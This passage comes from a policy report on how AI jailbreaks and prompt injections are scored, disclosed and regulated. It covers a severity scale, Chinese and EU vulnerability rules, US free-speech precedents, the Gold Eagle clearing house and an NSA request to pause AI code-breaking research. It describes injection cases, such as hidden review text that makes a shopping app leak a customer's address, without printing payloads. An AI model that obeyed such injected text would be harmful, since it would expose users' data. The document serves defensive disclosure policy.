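The Log4Shell jailbreak would have rated as serious in December 2021 but rates 0 today because its capability gain has fallen to zero. The other three axes count only when capability gain is above zero, however easy the jailbreak is to use. The floor rule doesn't prevent this drop, because it stops Anthropic from marking down a calculated score, and here the calculated score is itself lower.

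Publication can raise or lower the score, depending on what the author publishes. Suppose Maya has one jailbreak that gets a model to find flaws no other tool can find, and another that gets it to find flaws any scanner would catch.

| What Maya does | Capability gain | Discoverability | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the first jailbreak and keeps it confidential | Above zero | Zero | The other three scores decide it |
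| Publishes the first jailbreak | Unchanged | Full score | The total rises, and the level may rise with it |
| Reports the second jailbreak and keeps it confidential | Zero | Doesn't matter | CJS-0 |
| Publishes the second jailbreak | Zero | Doesn't matter | CJS-0 |

If Maya instead publishes the flaws she found with her first jailbreak, and scanners can then detect them, the jailbreak becomes less useful to attackers. If it can't be used to find anything else, its capability gain eventually falls to zero. A researcher who wants to reduce the danger therefore has a reason to get the flaws fixed and published, even while she keeps the jailbreak secret.

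Because of the discoverability axis, a jailbreak gets a lower score, and so perhaps a slower repair, if its finder cooperates and stays quiet than if she posts it on X. The score makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but using it to decide whom to answer first rewards the less careful person. A vendor could avoid this by also working out the score the technique would get if it leaked, and setting the repair deadline by that.

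The scale probably would not have prevented the June order. Anthropic said Amazon's bypass added nothing to what weaker models could do, but officials disputed this. If Anthropic was right, the bypass would probably rate CJS-0. The scale's first axis compares a jailbreak's results with existing tools, as Anthropic did when it defended Fable 5, so the company has built its own side of the argument into the scale. The comparison is reasonable, but it settles little unless someone also tries the technique on harder targets.

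Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It also warns against relying on a severity score alone. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recently stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. CJS has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter would prefer the work to move to an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

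In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum is also made up of AI companies, so the objection about ownership applies to its rating too.

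## Which other laws and government measures could restrict publication?

The June order controlled access to a model but left people free to write about its jailbreak. Other laws and government requests come closer to controlling what people write, although few specifically address attacks on AI. The effect of each on an author depends on whom it binds, what material it covers and whether it exempts information that is already public.

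| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it reaches | Is public information exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's vulnerability rules | In force since 2021 | Product makers, network operators, and anyone who finds or publishes flaws | Flaws in hardware and software | Only from the ban on sending details abroad |
| The EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since September 2026 | Manufacturers | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents | No, but the duty is to report, not to keep quiet |
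| California's and New York's frontier AI laws | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York | Large AI developers | Safety plans and serious incidents | Doesn't arise |
| China's list of AI export controls | Draft, though exporters must already register | Exporters of listed technologies | 23 AI technologies | Yes |
| The US clearing house for software flaws | Operating | Nobody, because taking part is voluntary | Software vulnerabilities | Doesn't arise |
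| The US request about code-breaking research | Informal | Nobody legally, though companies reportedly complied | AI research into weaknesses in encryption | Unknown |

Of these measures, only China's 2021 rules are binding law restricting what independent researchers may publish. A similar American law would face a constitutional challenge.

### Encryption code and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop publication in advance. The closest precedents for attack prompts come from the 1990s, when Americans needed a licence to export strong encryption software.

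Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code. US rules treated posting the code online as an export, so he needed a licence, though he could have sent the same code abroad in a printed book. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and didn't let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

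Bernstein's victory isn't a binding precedent. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before the panel could rule. The case ended in 2003 without another decision on the main question.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that still stands, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The judges added that courts should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. They returned the case to a lower court because the export rules had changed, so they never decided whether the government could have required a licence.

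A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine's publisher to post a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order was aimed at what the program did, not at what it expressed. They upheld it even though copies were already circulating widely online.

These cases suggest that a general ban on publishing research about prompt injection would fail. They are less helpful on whether the government could restrict the text of a working injection. An injection is easier to recognise as speech than source code is, because anyone who reads English can understand it. But its author wrote it for a machine to obey, and a judge who followed *Corley* might let the government regulate that effect. None of the three courts had to decide whether an ordinary sentence loses protection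 because a computer will act on it.

The author's intent would probably matter too. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help murderers. Its position is very different from that of a researcher who reports an injection, waits for a fix and then prints the text in a paper, and much closer to that of someone who posts the text with a list of vulnerable companies and urges readers to rob them.

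Courts may also allow more restrictions on publication when the danger is extreme. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A court might therefore uphold an order against publishing a jailbroken model's instructions for making a pathogen but reject one against publishing the hidden text about kettles.

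### China's rules for people who find flaws

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. They require makers of hardware and software to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. They encourage researchers to report flaws but do not require it, and they restrict what researchers may publish.

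Suppose Lin, a researcher in Shanghai, finds that hidden text in a product review can make a Chinese company's shopping app reveal a customer's address. She may not publish the flaw before the company has a fix. If she thinks the public needs to know sooner, she has to consult the company and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess the case before she can publish. When she publishes, she must include the fix or some other protection. She may not exaggerate the danger or release a tool made specifically for exploiting flaws to endanger networks.

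Until the flaw is public, Lin may not give the details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. If the same technique works on Copilot, she can tell Microsoft about Copilot. But she can't send the unpublished details of the Chinese app's flaw to CERT/CC, a coordinator whose job includes warning other vendors.

The rules don't define "vulnerability" precisely, and they predate the term "prompt injection". Lin's finding very likely counts, because the app is software and the flaw exposes a customer's data. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write something forbidden fits less clearly. The tendency of language models to follow instructions in their input isn't a flaw in any particular product.

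If the authorities treated that tendency as a vulnerability, the ban on publishing before a repair could last forever. They don't seem to apply the rules this way, since researchers at Chinese universities regularly publish papers on injection and jailbreaks. A cautious researcher with a working attack on a named Chinese product still has good reason to wait for a repair before publishing.

In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the software. Chinese media reported that the industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported it to the ministry as well. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that reports sent to the ministry also reach China's civilian intelligence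 service. A foreign vendor that receives a report from Lin may have to assume that Chinese intelligence could learn of the flaw before it is fixed.

### Companies' duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also makes companies report flaws to public bodies, but it doesn't restrict researchers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no more than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

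The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection fits this definition well, and the word "susceptibility" could cover even a model's general tendency to follow outside instructions. But the act applies to products with digital elements, such as a phone app and the remote services it needs to work, so an assistant that people use only through a website may fall outside it.

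The reporting duty also applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. Maya's tests on her own account wouldn't count. EchoLeak wouldn't have triggered a report either, because Microsoft found no affected customers. A thief's successful injection against a shopping app would count. It is harder to say whether a jailbreak qualifies when the user attacks only the safeguards on her own conversation.

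Maya may report a flaw voluntarily, and the act doesn't stop her from publishing it. It could still give vendors another reason to ask her for a longer embargo, because if she publishes a working injection and criminals use it the next day, the vendor has 24 hours to warn the authorities. But from December 2027 manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and normally publish information about flaws they have fixed, which should make more of this material public.

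In a 2023 open letter, security experts objected to an early draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act because dozens of government agencies would learn about unpatched flaws. The final act lets national response teams delay passing on sensitive reports. The concern is greater for prompt injection, because a flaw that a vendor can't fully fix could stay useful to anyone who obtained the report.

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law restricts a researcher who publishes a jailbreak.

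### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to foreigners' use of it through a website or app. The draft is therefore narrower than the American letter about Fable 5, which covered remote access. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

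The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, so foreign readers could keep using a jailbreak dataset already published in Shanghai even if the final list covered such material. It is less clear how the draft would treat new releases, but the ministry proposes simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some first releases would need a licence. By contrast, the American exclusion for published information lets authors send a manuscript abroad before it becomes public.

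A jailbreak prompt isn't obviously a model, an agent or a computing cluster, so the draft seems more likely to matter to a researcher who has trained a model to write attacks, as Owiredu-Ashley did, and wants to share it with a foreign laboratory. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the proposal already requires exporters to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, until the final list takes effect.

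### The American clearing house for software flaws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury and other agencies to form an AI cybersecurity clearing house within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could join voluntarily. The clearing house would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check reported flaws, and help decide which ones companies should fix first.

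The clearing house, called Gold Eagle, was formed on 14 July, according to the law firm Steptoe. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. It can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration hadn't said who would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

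In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software, also called Gold Eagle, that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used for that work. CISA said the software would supplement companies' own programmes, not replace them.

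Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first. Moussouris questioned whether Gold Eagle would fix the gaps that recent incidents had exposed in how organisations handle flaws.

The order mentions only software vulnerabilities and patches, so Gold Eagle isn't the clearing house for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. A flaw like EchoLeak could qualify, because Microsoft could fix it. But there is no patch to distribute for a universal jailbreak that works on four companies' models, and the order doesn't provide for grading such a jailbreak or checking its output.

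The order also invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. It adds that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. This limit applies only to the section on early access, so it didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Fable 5. It also covers models, not research findings, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

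The government may already be doing something close to preclearance. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

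### The request to pause code-breaking research

VandeHei also describes private talks that began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

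The NSA made its request before the news came out in early December. Reuters' anonymous sources, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said Anthropic had held back such research since October and Google's had almost stopped in November. They said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did.

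The companies haven't confirmed a pause. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate danger and didn't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

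The companies are also strengthening their models' safeguards to stop users from developing new attacks on widely used encryption. Even cryptographers with no connection to the NSA or the two companies may therefore run into the same false positives as other security researchers.

According to Reuters, the NSA is considering stricter rules that might require people in the AI industry to hold a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work and might let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was right for the government to decide who sees such work and when.

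A security clearance could restrict publication even without a licensing rule like the one Bernstein challenged. People who get access to classified information normally sign an agreement not to disclose it, and some must submit their writing for review before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without review, even though the government didn't claim that the book contained secrets. A cryptographer at an AI company who signed a similar agreement might therefore have to accept limits on publishing that the government would struggle to impose by regulation.

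An informal request is harder to challenge in court because there may be no written order. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may persuade private parties but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. Nobody has shown that the NSA threatened the companies, but after the Fable 5 order, Anthropic could reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused.

### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

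Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks the government should distinguish between disclosing discoveries carefully and making fewer of them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems already in use, particularly if defenders need time to prepare.

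But she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so they would have less reason to trust one that nobody is allowed to attack. She also doubts that a few companies or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. The joint statement cites her on this point, which would be inconsistent if the companies had in fact paused.

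Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in continued confidence in cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, but it doesn't fully address the officials' fear of theft. A pause might delay a rival who relies on stealing American work, because a spy can't steal a result that nobody has produced. It wouldn't delay a rival who can make the discovery independently, and it would also delay the warning to everyone else.

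### How far the comparison with prompt injection holds

Goldwasser's distinction applies well to prompt injection, because a researcher can keep looking for attacks while holding back the working text. The case for a long silence applies much less well. Organisations can replace weak encryption with newer standards based on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Secrecy about the old weaknesses can protect people during the move, although it can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and may decode later. Vendors of language models have no such replacement, so silence until one arrived might never end.

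The NSA could also give a useful warning without revealing the weakness, because a bank doesn't need to know how an attack works to install new encryption. Companies that defend AI agents often need to know how an attack works, both to train filters, as Peng and colleagues did, and to check that a repair works. A pause in attack research would deprive them of this information.

Secrecy is also easier to keep when few people can make the discovery. The encryption weaknesses were discovered using unreleased models at two companies, whereas anyone can try to write an injection. The injections most comparable to those weaknesses are scarce attacks like the ones Google DeepMind's agents found against Gemini 4 Argon. Withholding the text of such an attack for a while makes sense, but if the company stopped looking for more, it would be releasing agents to the public knowing less about how a thief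 might control them.
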